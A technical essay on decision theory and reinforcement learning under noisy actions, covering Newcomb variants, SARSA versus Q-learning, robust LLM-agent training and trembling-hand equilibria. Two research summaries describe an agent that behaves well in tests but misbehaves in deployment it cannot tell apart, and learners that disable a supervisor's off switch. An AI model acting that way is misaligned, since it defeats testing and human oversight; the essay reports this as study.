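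The method fails when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. If the predictor foresaw two-boxing, the large box is empty, so a one-boxer never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. One-boxing and two-boxing therefore have the same worst case, in which the agent leaves with $1,000, and the theory ranks them equally.

Pseudocausality fails here. It requires that outcomes never depend on what an agent would do in situations of probability zero. More exactly, if everything that could happen to an agent with policy π is consistent with policy π′, then both policies must lead to the same distribution of outcomes. A two-boxer finds an empty box and takes both boxes. A one-boxer would do the same on finding an empty box, yet gets a million. The condition is natural because an agent that observes something it thought impossible should conclude that it misunderstood the problem.

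A weaker condition, stability, is enough for the results below. A problem is stable if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal. Suppose the predictor instead leaves the large box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take one box if the large box is empty and both if it is full. An agent that follows it always finds the large box full and gets $1,001,000. This problem is stable because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty does see it empty, and then acts differently from the best policy. It isn't pseudocausal, because the best policy's payoff depends on what the agent would do with an empty box that it never sees.

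| Problem | Pseudocausal | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | yes | yes |
| Transparent boxes, forecast about an empty box | no | yes |
| Transparent boxes, forecast about a full box | no | no |
| The same, with d above 0 | yes | yes |

For every stable problem, disambiguative and functional decision theory recommend the same policy once the agent faces the problem enough times in a row. To see why, suppose the agent always follows π*, and consider rounds with a false forecast that would raise its loss above the best achievable level. Because the problem is stable, the agent has some chance of contradicting the forecast in each such round. Let a < 1 be the highest probability of getting through one of these rounds without a contradiction. The probability of getting through m of them without a contradiction is then at most aᵐ. Harmful forecasts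 can therefore matter only in a limited number of rounds, whose share of the total shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. A similar theorem holds for discounted losses as the discount factor approaches 1.

In the noisy transparent problem with d = 0.01, the loss is about 0.999 for getting $1,000 and 0.001 for getting $1,000,000. In a single round, both policies have a worst-case total of 0.989, so the theory still ranks them equally. The one-boxer's worst-case average falls to about 0.37 over 100 rounds and about 0.037 over 1,000 rounds, while the two-boxer's stays at 0.989.

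The number of rounds needed for this grows roughly in proportion to 1/d. If d is one in a million, 1,000 rounds reduce the one-boxer's figure only to 0.998, compared with 0.999 for the two-boxer. As with the settler's patience and her slips, the result depends on the order of limits. One-boxing clearly does better if the noise is fixed and the number of rounds keeps growing, but its advantage disappears if the number of rounds is fixed and the noise shrinks to zero.

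Disambiguative decision theory is also odd in that adding the same constant to every loss can change what it recommends. Deleted histories don't incur the constant, so a larger constant makes scenarios with deletions look less harmful. As the constant grows without bound, the limit is an idealized version of the theory that considers only scenarios with no deletions. This version finds an optimal policy in any stable problem without repetition.

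That version is hard to combine with learning. With transparent boxes, it recommends one-boxing when d is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ but ranks both choices equally when d is 0, and an agent could not distinguish these cases with any realistic amount of data. The original version avoids such a jump only by requiring repetition, but a learner has to face its problem repeatedly anyway.

### Learners that hold the policy fixed

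Bell and colleagues illustrate the difficulty for learners with a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful days look better because they have fewer accidents. But if the car is always careful and people know it, they may cut in front of it more often, an effect that the daily comparison doesn't measure.

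Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. If another action were better, the learner would eventually estimate a higher reward for it and move away from the policy. Standard update rules such as Q-learning and SARSA make the estimates accurate in continuous problems if the learner explores forever and its learning rates are suitable.

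In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that converges earns 5 instead of 10, even though the limit under trembles is to one-box. Endless exploration rules out one-boxing. A learner that stops trying an action may never correct its estimate of that action's value, so only a weaker theorem applies to it. This theorem requires only that the actions the learner keeps taking have equal value, and any deterministic policy, including one-boxing, meets that requirement.

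Sometimes no learner of this kind can converge to the optimum, whether it explores forever or not. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability p, and the expected rewards are

first action: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

second action: −100(p − 1/2)²

A policy that takes the first action with probability p is worth p − 100(p − 1/2)², which is highest at p = 0.505, with a value of about 0.50. But whatever p is, the first action is better than the second by 1, so a learner keeps shifting towards it. Always taking the first action earns −24, and always taking the second earns −25. A learner that converges must end up with one of these two policies. The limit under trembles is p = 0.505, because small trembles don't prevent an agent from choosing that policy.

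Kakutani's theorem again guarantees that every continuous problem has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may not reach one. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward except when it explores. As its exploration fades, it never randomizes evenly, so it cannot converge.

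A softmax learner follows a Boltzmann policy based on its estimates, so it can approach a randomized policy. Bell and colleagues simulated one in a version of the problem where dying in Aleppo still earns 5. If its temperature fell slowly enough, it reliably learned to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is optimal. But they also constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, and any small imbalance pushes the learner further from that policy. They proved that a softmax learner almost surely does not converge to it.

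Bell and colleagues suspect that rock-paper-scissors has the same effect when the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations, ε-greedy learners switched between actions in longer and longer cycles. A learner could in principle avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead, but they leave open how practical that would be.

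### One policy in many places

A predictor might work by running a copy of the agent. If the agent can't tell whether it is the copy, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which the same policy chooses twice. In the small version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing as the copy adds 10 to the real payoff, and one-boxing in reality subtracts 5. The net gain of 5 is the slope of 5 + 5p, but the value-based learner counts only the loss of 5.

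The same reasoning works for any agent that remembers nothing and chooses on the basis of its current observation o. Increasing the probability of an action a changes the policy's value at the rate

sum over states s that produce observation o of (expected number of visits to s) × Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a once in s and following the current policy afterwards. An optimal policy takes only actions for which this sum is highest. Otherwise, moving a little probability to a better action would raise the value. The converse is false, because a policy can pass this test without being the best one overall.

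Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, call policies that pass the test CDT equilibria, after causal decision theory, because the agent considers changing only one action at a time. One of their applications is testing an AI system in simulations that it can't distinguish from deployment. Suppose an agent faces two tests and then deployment, and remembers nothing between them. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0 and the process ends. In deployment it earns 1 for behaving well and 10 for misbehaving. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected reward is

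10g² − 9g³

The best policy is g = 20/27, or about 0.74, which earns about 1.83. Always misbehaving earns 0, yet it is also a CDT equilibrium, because changing a single action would get the agent past only one of the two tests. Trembles remove this bad equilibrium if they make the agent behave well at least occasionally, because the slope is then positive and increasing g is worthwhile.

Trembles can't help if the bad policy is a strict local optimum. Change the example so that the tester skips each test with probability 1/5 and deploys the agent immediately. The expected reward becomes

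(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

which peaks at about 2.43 when g is 0.55. Always misbehaving earns 2, and the expected reward falls as g rises from 0 to about 0.02. The bad equilibrium therefore survives any tremble size below about 0.04. Comparing all policies at each tremble size would still lead to 0.55, but improving the policy in small steps can get stuck near 0.

Finding the best policy overall is NP-hard, even approximately, so local methods, which improve a policy in small steps, are often the only option for large problems. Tewolde and colleagues compared methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum finished on only 28% of them. Gradient descent converged on 72%, and a variant of regret matching, which favors actions that would have earned more than the current policy, converged on 90%. Regret matching reached the best value found by any method on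 about 70% of problems, and gradient descent did so on 44%. On the problems in their main comparison that the global solver finished, the local methods also found an optimal policy. But they also construct a problem where both gradient descent and regret matching converge to a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best.

The same issue arises when several agents share one policy and one payoff. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022), two identical taxis can each drive to one of two groups of passengers. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average.

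Emmons and colleagues prove that any locally optimal shared policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no single agent can improve the payoff by changing its own policy, even drastically. If one agent could gain by switching to some action, all of them could shift a small probability δ to that action. The chance that exactly one agent's action changes is proportional to δ, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to δ². The gain therefore outweighs any harm from several agents switching at once when δ is small enough, which means the original policy wasn't locally optimal.

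This doesn't protect a team against several agents changing at once. If one taxi chooses the first group with probability 0.51, the other earns 1.51 by choosing the second group and 1.49 by choosing the first, so it should always choose the second. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared policy withstands small joint changes exactly when it is deterministic. In games with random payoffs, 36% to 60% of the best shared policies they found were randomized and therefore unstable, depending on the numbers of players and actions. Uniform trembles would not reveal this instability in the taxi game, because adding uniform slips to a 50/50 choice leaves it 50/50.

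## Which policy does a learner reach when its own actions are noisy?

A learner that explores sometimes takes an action other than the one it thinks best, and these deviations act as trembles. Whether they affect the policy it learns depends on how it values the next state. In ordinary decision problems, where the environment doesn't depend on the policy, Q-learning finds a policy that is best without trembles, while SARSA finds one that is best with them if exploration continues at a fixed rate. If exploration fades out and several policies tie for best, neither algorithm reliably settles on a robust optimum.

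### Two ways to value the next state

Both algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. Suppose the learner takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in s′. Q-learning then makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · largest Q(s′, b) over all b in A(s′))

where α is the learning rate, the weight given to new experience. SARSA waits until the learner has chosen its next action a′, and then makes the update

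Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · Q(s′, a′))

SARSA is named after what its update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. If the next action a′ is an exploratory mistake, its low value lowers the estimate for the previous state and action.

In the original example, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to arriving on the ledge, no matter how often the learner steps off. An ε-greedy SARSA learner includes the falls in its average, so it assigns the ledge its value in the perturbed problem, 10 − 55ε.

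### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares in between are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Rewards are undiscounted.

The expected returns of three routes are

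| Route | No slips | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −46 |
| One row further up | −15 | about −21 |
| Along the top row | −17 | about −22 |

(After a slip, the learner continues in its new row, except that on the two safer routes it climbs back out of the row beside the cliff.)

Q-learning learns the edge route because it is the shortest. While exploring at a rate of 0.1, it falls about 0.3 times per trip and earns about −46, although it estimates the start's value at −13. SARSA's estimates include the falls, so they favor a route further from the edge. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, point out that falling also makes it harder for a learner to gather the experience it needs from the rest of the route.

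Once exploration stops, the edge is the better route by 2. It is already better when ε is below about 0.008, so the robust optimum also takes the edge from the start. Further up the grid, going right first and going down first are equally short, so an ordinary optimum can do either, but a robust optimum stays away from the edge until the last column.

### Fading and fixed exploration

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proves that SARSA converges in finite problems where the learner can get from every state to every other, so the result does not cover problems with traps. The proof also requires the learning rates to sum to infinity and their squares to have a finite sum.

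The theorem on fading exploration requires the learner to try every action infinitely often in every state, and to choose the action with the highest estimated value with a probability that approaches 1. One suitable exploration rate is c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, so the learner keeps trying every action. With a rate of 1/n², the sum would be finite and the learner would eventually stop exploring.

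Under these conditions, SARSA's estimates converge to the true optimal values, and its behavior converges to an ordinary optimum. To prove this, Singh and colleagues write SARSA's target as Q-learning's target plus

γ · (Q(s′, a′) − largest Q(s′, b) over all b in A(s′))

On average, Q-learning's target shrinks the estimates' error by a factor of γ. The extra term vanishes because the estimates stay bounded and the learner takes inferior actions less and less often.

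Some learners never stop exploring and instead rank the actions by estimated value, choosing each rank with a fixed probability, as in ε-greedy exploration with a fixed ε. With this kind of exploration, SARSA converges to the best policy among those that explore in the same way. This is because each ranking of the actions acts as a single action in a new decision problem. The best ranking puts the most valuable action first, since the first rank has the highest probability. With ε-greedy exploration, solving this new problem is equivalent to solving M(ε), so SARSA reaches the fixed-noise optimum.

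SARSA can converge to a robust optimum without taking a limit if it always explores at a fixed rate below some ε₀, because one policy is optimal for all trembles smaller than ε₀. But the learner doesn't know ε₀, and it learns slowly when it rarely explores. Singh and colleagues also find permanent exploration somewhat self-contradictory, because the learning rate goes to zero and the learner eventually learns nothing from what it tries.

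Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the total reward of whole episodes, behave similarly. According to *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017), a standard version with fixed ε converges to the best ε-greedy policy. Lowering ε to zero leads to the ordinary optimum, but if ε falls too fast, the learner can converge prematurely to a worse policy because it never evaluates some favorable states.

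### Why fading exploration doesn't break ties

Suppose the walker repeats her trip from the fork, with each trip counting separately. The ledge and the path both give a reward of 10, but only the path is robust. Once Q-learning has learned the rewards, it values both routes at exactly 10 at any exploration rate, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that algorithms typically pick the tied action with the smallest index. If the programmer listed the ledge first, the learner takes the ledge.

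SARSA seems more promising, because at a fixed ε it values the path 50ε higher than the ledge. But the exploration rate c/n falls too fast for this difference to decide the matter. Suppose the learner already knows what each final step pays, and estimates each route's value by averaging over its trips there. Early luck has made the ledge look better, so the learner has taken it a million times. With c close to 1, it should have fallen about seven times and explored the path about seven times. Suppose it stepped sideways on one of those seven trips along the path. Its estimates are then

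ledge: 10 − 110 × 7/1,000,000 = 9.999

path: 10 − 10 × 1/7 = 8.57

The learner stays on the ledge because seven falls hardly change an average over a million trips, while one harmless slip changes an average over seven a lot. Both estimates still converge to 10, consistent with the theorem, but early luck determines which route the learner prefers. The learner can get stuck on the path in the same way.

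Exploration that fades more slowly can fix this. If the learner prefers the path and makes N trips with ε roughly constant, it visits the ledge about εN/2 times, and the random error in its estimate for the ledge is about 110/√N. This error must be much smaller than 50ε, so N must be well above 5/ε², or about 50,000 trips at ε = 0.01. An exploration rate proportional to 1/t after t trips decreases far too quickly for the learner to make enough trips near each value of ε. A rate proportional to t^(−1/3) decreases slowly enough, but the extra exploration causes many more falls.

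| Learner | Exploration | Policy it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | any that tries everything forever | ordinary optimum, with ties broken arbitrarily |
| SARSA | fading as c/n | ordinary optimum, with ties depending on early luck |
| SARSA | fixed ε | fixed-noise optimum, which is robust if ε is below ε₀ |

### Planning for slips without waiting for them

A learner can also calculate the effect of slips instead of sampling it. Shani and colleagues analyze a rule from the 1990s that replaces the largest Q(s′, b) in the Q-learning update with the weighted average used for M(ε), which gives weight 1 − ε to the best action's value and ε to the mean value of all actions. They prove that the estimates converge to the values of the fixed-noise optimum. This update doesn't depend on which action the learner takes next, so the ε in the rule doesn't have to match the exploration rate. A learner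 could explore at a rate of 0.1 but plan for 0.001. It would then value the ledge at 9.945 and the path at 9.995, so it would choose the path. It needs to fall only once to learn the value of stepping sideways.

Shani and colleagues also prove that the fixed-noise optimum for a given ε never does worse when the actual error rate is lower than ε. Designers can therefore train with exploration and switch it off afterwards without hurting performance. The result doesn't hold for Gaussian noise added to continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, where reducing the noise can make the same policy perform worse.

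Planning for slips costs some reward but makes the learner less sensitive to errors in its estimates. If the estimated values are off by at most δ, the learner's loss compared with the best noise-free policy is at most

[εL + 2(1 − ε)γδ] / (1 − γ)

where L is the highest average cost of a tremble in any state. For a given δ, increasing ε lowers this bound only if L is less than 2γδ, that is, if even the most dangerous slip costs less than about twice the estimation error. Near a cliff, this is unlikely.

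One experiment shows how planning for noise can make a learner too cautious. The goal is on the far side of a narrow passage beside a cliff, and the near side offers tiny rewards. The learner needs a lot of exploration to discover the passage, but at ε = 0.3 the optimal policy under that fixed noise stays on the near side forever. Reducing ε to 0.1 around the passage improved performance, but this required knowing in advance where the danger was.

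Shani and colleagues compared a standard deep Q-learning method in five Atari games with a version that treats exploration noise as part of the environment by recording the action the learner chose, even when exploration replaced it. With 1% exploration in training and 0.1% in testing, the modified version raised the average score from 9,049 to 12,846 in River Raid and from 1,720 to 2,686 in Frostbite, but lowered it slightly from 402 to 392 in Breakout. These results may overstate the method's benefit, because Shani and colleagues chose games where one wrong move can end an episode. They also could not prove that this simple version converges.

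Tessler and colleagues' paper on action-robust learning, which shares two authors with this work, replaces the random slip with an adversary's choice. Their basic algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary by one step. They prove that it converges to the worst-case optimum. Some deterministic policy is optimal if the adversary occasionally takes over completely, but the agent may have to randomize if the adversary instead shifts every action slightly. Later work, including the 2023 and 2025 papers mentioned earlier, kept the worst-case approach.

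Convergence theorems of this kind don't bound how long learning takes. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gave the first bounds on regret and on the amount of experience needed for ε-greedy and similar exploration. It defines a "myopic exploration gap", which depends on the decision problem, the way the learner explores and the functions it uses to estimate values. The experience needed grows with the inverse square of this gap, which helps explain why simple exploration works well in some tasks and fails in others.

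### When the executed action isn't the intended one

So far the learner's own exploration has caused the slips. A faulty motor or a supervisor can also replace an action, and the replacement may depend on what the learner intended. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add to the ordinary decision problem a function that gives the probability of each executed action for each state and policy. They compare four objectives, which all lead to an optimal policy when nothing modifies the actions:

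1. Reward maximization looks for the policy with the highest total reward, modifications included. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the better ones, have this objective.
2. Bellman optimality values the next state as if the best action will follow, as Q-learning does.
3. The virtual policy value uses a next action drawn from the learner's own policy, even if something else is executed. "Virtual SARSA" has this objective.
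4. The empirical policy value uses the next action that is actually executed. "Empirical SARSA" has this objective.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to a policy that would be optimal if the learner's actions were not modified. Empirical SARSA converges to a policy that satisfies its objective if such a policy exists, but one may not. All three results require the learner to experience every action in every state infinitely often. An ε-greedy learner may fail to do this, since the modifications can block its exploration.

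A variant of the ledge example shows how the policies differ. Suppose the path always gives a reward of 8. On the ledge, the walker can crawl safely for a reward of 9 or run for a reward of 10. When she tries to run, she steps off the ledge with probability 0.2 and gets −100. The learner records the executed action, so it attributes a fall to stepping sideways and not to its decision to run.

| Learner | Route | Intended action on the ledge | Actual expected reward |
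|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual SARSA | ledge | run | −12 |
| Empirical SARSA | path | run | 8 |
| Reward maximization | ledge | crawl | 9 |

Q-learning keeps running and falling. Empirical SARSA learns that the ledge has a value of −12 under its own behavior, so it avoids the ledge, but it never learns to crawl. Its estimates include the effect of future slips but not how the present choice of action affects the chance of slipping now. With uniform trembles this omission makes no difference, because a slip has the same probability and the same effects whichever action the learner intended. Empirical SARSA then reaches the fixed-noise optimum, as in the theorem of Singh and colleagues.

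Recording the intended action would fix Q-learning in this example, because running would then average −12 and crawling would average 9. Langlois and Everitt note that this fix requires the modification to depend only on what the policy does in the current state.

In one experiment, the learner could drink whisky on its way across a grid to a goal. Drinking gave a small reward, but afterwards random actions often replaced the intended ones. In 15 training runs, Q-learning and virtual SARSA typically learned to drink, while empirical SARSA and an evolution strategy learned to avoid the whisky. In another grid, a supervisor could stop the learner unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone, and the other two learned to disable it. A learner that accounts for modifications to its actions avoids situations that make them random, but it also has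 a reason to evade supervision. Designers who want a learner to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone must decide which modifications it should treat as part of the environment.

### Language-model agents with altered networks

In language-model agents, noise can come from changes to the network itself. Operators often remove parts of a trained model (pruning) or store its weights with fewer bits (quantization) so that it needs less memory or computation. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much these changes harm agents trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike independent trembles at each step, pruning lasts for the whole task, so the agent can repeat the same mistake. This is closer to the whole-plan trembles of game theory than to the walker's occasional missteps.

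They call a policy robust if a random alteration of limited size has probability at most b of lowering its return more than η below its average return under such alterations. The size limit stays fixed, so this definition is closer to the fixed-noise optimum than to a limit under shrinking noise. It also doesn't require good performance, because a policy that always fails never falls below its own average.

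Their limit-point theorem applies to sequences of policy updates in which each update's guaranteed average improvement is large relative to its variation across alterations. If the set of policies is compact, returns are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and the initial policy's return already varies little, then the sequence has at least one limit point, and every limit point is robust in their sense. The proof adds up the small increases in variation that the updates allow and shows that the total stays below the required level.

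The theorem's conditions are demanding. If η is a tenth of the range of possible returns and b is 0.1, each update may reduce performance for at most about one alteration in 100,000. To ensure this, the guaranteed average improvement must be at least 316 times its standard deviation. A learner that never changes its policy also satisfies the update condition, so the theorem guarantees robustness but not that the final policy is close to optimal.

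The practical algorithm, SPrPO, relies on rougher estimates. During training it adds random noise to the network's internal channels, with less noise in the channels that affect performance most. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. The success rates, averaged over three training runs, were

| Change to the trained network | Ordinary training | Equal noise in all channels | SPrPO |
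|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 50.6% | 60.0% |
| Random noise in the channels | 18.7% | 17.9% | 30.1% |
| Randomly removing 5% of channels | 12.2% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| Pruning 20% of channels | 2.3% | 0.3% | 12.4% |
| Pruning 40% of individual weights | 42.0% | 34.3% | 50.2% |
| Storing weights with 6 bits | 45.2% | 39.8% | 55.7% |

Equal noise in all channels made the agent worse on every test, so training with noise is not enough. SPrPO improved every result, including those for pruning and quantization, which it never encountered in training. But a 12% success rate after losing a fifth of the channels is still too low to be usable, and with 4-bit weights all the methods fell to single-digit success rates. SPrPO also increased the time per training step from about 111 to 197 seconds.

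### Nearly deterministic environments

The environment's response to an action can also be noisy. In upside-down reinforcement learning, a learner acts, observes which goal it reached and after how many steps, and then uses supervised learning to predict which action to take when given that goal and number of steps. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this method still works when the environment is slightly noisy.

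The method provably finds optimal policies in deterministic environments, and its success rate after any finite number of training rounds changes continuously as small amounts of noise are added. For unlimited training, continuity has been proved only in two special cases, including when the deterministic problem has a unique optimal policy. In one example environment that is already random, an arbitrarily small further change makes the success rate jump. If each new policy is mixed with uniformly random actions, much as in ε-greedy exploration, the continuity result near deterministic environments is no longer limited to special cases.

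A learner's choice between tied actions may be discontinuous even when its success rate is continuous. Suppose a learner always pursues the same goal and can reach it in one step by either of two actions. In each round, imitation multiplies the odds of choosing the first action over the second by the ratio of their success probabilities. If both always succeed, the ratio is 1 and the learner keeps its initial preference. If the first succeeds with probability 0.999 and the second with probability 0.99, the odds grow by about 0.9% per round. From even odds, the learner chooses the safer action about 71% of the time after 100 rounds and almost always after 1,000. With any fixed difference in risk, the learner chooses the safer action after enough training, but the number of rounds this takes grows without bound as the noise shrinks.

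## Do learning players reach trembling-hand equilibria?

Learning players do not always reach a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, even though each player's exploration acts as a tremble for the others. Garrido-Merchán calls this equilibrium the concept "that an ε-greedy learner implicitly targets", which is true in his own example but not of learning in general. Common learning rules tend toward strict equilibria, which trembles never rule out. Where payoffs tie and perfection would make a difference, the result depends on how players explore, how quickly they stop exploring, and sometimes where they start.

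### Testing the claim

In the shared-payoff game from earlier, the row player chooses a or b, the column player chooses c or d, and both earn 1 unless they play (a, d), which gives both 0. Only (b, c) is perfect.

Suppose both players are ε-greedy with a fixed ε. The column player's slips make b better than a by at least ε/2, so the row player prefers b once her estimates are accurate enough, and the column player likewise prefers c. In other games too, if the players' greedy actions stop changing and their estimates become accurate, each greedy action is a best response to the others' trembling play, so the players have reached an equilibrium of the perturbed game. If the same greedy actions remain an equilibrium as ε shrinks to zero, they form a perfect equilibrium.

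Softmax players can fail to reach a trembling-hand equilibrium even in this small game. Suppose each player knows her true expected payoffs and follows a Boltzmann policy with temperature τ. If the row player almost never plays a, the column player loses almost nothing by playing d, so she plays c and d about equally often. The row player would then lose about 1/2 by playing a, so she continues to play it very rarely. At τ = 0.1, the row player plays a with probability 0.008 and the column player plays d with probability 0.48. As τ goes to zero, these probabilities approach 0 and 1/2, so in the limit the column player plays the weakly dominated action d half the time.

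There is also a symmetric solution, in which a and d each have probability 0.16 at τ = 0.1, and it does converge to (b, c), but it is unstable. If the row player plays a slightly less often, the column player loses less by playing d, so she plays it more, which gives the row player another reason to avoid a.

This also undermines Garrido-Merchán's comparison of Boltzmann exploration with proper equilibrium. Proper equilibrium requires the worse of two actions to be far rarer even if it is only slightly worse, whereas a softmax player chooses two actions almost equally often when their values differ by much less than the temperature.

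### How much noise, and for how long

An ε-greedy player with a fixed ε reaches, at best, an equilibrium for that amount of noise. This equilibrium is the counterpart of a single learner's fixed-noise optimum. Persistent noise can also reduce cooperation. *Decoding trust* (2023) treats the continuing exploration of two experienced Q-learners as a trembling hand. In its simulations of a trust game, trust and trustworthiness fell steadily as the exploration rate rose.

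Fading exploration causes the same difficulty here as for a single learner, and random payoffs make it worse. Suppose each payoff of 1 in the shared-payoff game is a fair gamble between 0 and 2, and the row player currently prefers a. In N rounds with ε roughly constant, she tries b about εN/2 times, so the random error in her average for b is about 1/√(εN/2). This error must be well below b's advantage of ε/2, so N must be well above 8/ε³, which is 8 million rounds at ε = 0.01. Exploration that fades in proportion to t^(−1/3), which was slow enough for the walker, is only borderline here, and exploration that fades as 1/t fades far too fast.

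The players may also never settle. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomize evenly. As in Death in Damascus, ε-greedy players can't converge to this equilibrium. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) reviews earlier work and reports that fully independent Q-learners had been proved to converge to Nash equilibria only for two players, in zero-sum games and some games with shared interests.

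### What players never find out

Without exploration, learners can settle on something that isn't an equilibrium at all. Chasparis studies players who increase the probability of whatever action they just took, in proportion to what it paid. All payoffs are positive, so even a poor action reinforces itself. Take a player who starts with two equally likely actions and a learning rate of 1/2. If the first action pays 1, taking it halves the probability of the other. The probability that she takes the first action every time, forever, is

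(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

however much the other action pays. A small fixed probability of choosing at random prevents players from converging to a combination of actions that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

More sophisticated players can get stuck because of their beliefs. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed in 1993, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them. Her beliefs about moves that nobody tries can still be wrong. A Nash equilibrium also requires each player to be right about everything that affects her choice.

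A game from Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, shows the difference. A restaurant chooses high- or low-quality ingredients, while a food critic and an ordinary diner each decide whether to eat there or order pizza at home. The restaurant earns less per customer from good ingredients, but the critic's review adds or subtracts 2.5:

| Who comes | High quality | Low quality |
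|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Diner only | 1 | 2 |
| Critic only | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose pizza is worth 0 to either customer, a good meal is worth 1, and a bad one is worth −2. The critic gets an extra 1 for writing a review, and each customer loses 0.5 if both come.

If the restaurant buys good ingredients but both customers think it buys bad ones, they stay at home and order pizza. They then learn nothing about the restaurant's food, so they never correct their mistake. The restaurant earns 0 whatever it buys, so it has no reason to change. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the diner would gain 1 by going.

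### Trembles as experiments

If the restaurant really does buy bad ingredients, staying at home is a Nash equilibrium. Whether it is perfect depends on who is more likely to turn up by mistake. If the critic comes with probability c and the diner with probability d, the restaurant gains

4c(1 − d) − d(1 − c) + 3cd = 4c − d

by switching to good ingredients. It therefore keeps buying bad ones if the diner slips more than four times as often as the critic. Selten's definition allows this pattern, so the equilibrium is perfect. It is also proper, because properness compares only mistakes by the same player.

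Fudenberg and He exclude it by interpreting trembles as deliberate experiments. The critic has more reason than the diner to try the restaurant because she is paid for her review. For the same food, she gets at least 0.5 more from a crowded restaurant than the diner gets from an empty one. So whenever the diner would be willing to go, the critic strictly prefers to go, whatever the diner does. Fudenberg and He call the critic "more compatible" with going than the diner.

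A player-compatible equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games, as in Selten's definition, with one extra condition. If one player is more compatible with an action than another player is with hers, the first player's minimum probability of playing her action must be at least as high as the second player's. In the restaurant game, this condition makes c at least d, so 4c − d is positive, the restaurant buys good ingredients, and both customers come.

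A simple calculation shows why the critic experiments more. Suppose each customer believes that all restaurants are good with probability q and otherwise all bad, so a single visit settles the matter. Leave out crowding, and let the discount factor be 0.9. A diner who finds good food gets 1 per period from then on, which is worth 10 in total, so a visit is worthwhile if

10q > 2(1 − q)

or q > 1/6. For the critic, good food is worth 20 in total and a bad meal costs only 1, so she goes if q > 1/21. For beliefs between these thresholds, only critics try the restaurant. Fudenberg and He prove that the more compatible player experiments more in a class of games, both for players who maximize expected discounted payoffs and for players who follow a simpler rule based on optimistic estimates.

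Their second example has two players on each side of a market. Each can be active or inactive, and active players on opposite sides form links. For every link, a player pays her own cost and receives her partner's quality. In one version, low-cost players have a cost of 14 and a quality of 30, while high-cost players have a cost of 19 and a quality of 10. Suppose players are active only as an experiment, low-cost ones with probability p and high-cost ones with probability r. A high-cost player then expects to earn 11p − 9r by being active. Low-cost players have more reason to experiment, so p is at least r, which makes this payoff positive and leads everyone to become active.

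If the qualities are swapped, being active earns a high-cost player 11r − 9p and a low-cost player 16r − 4p. Both are negative when p is more than four times r, so "no links" can survive. Perfect and proper equilibrium do not distinguish between the two versions.

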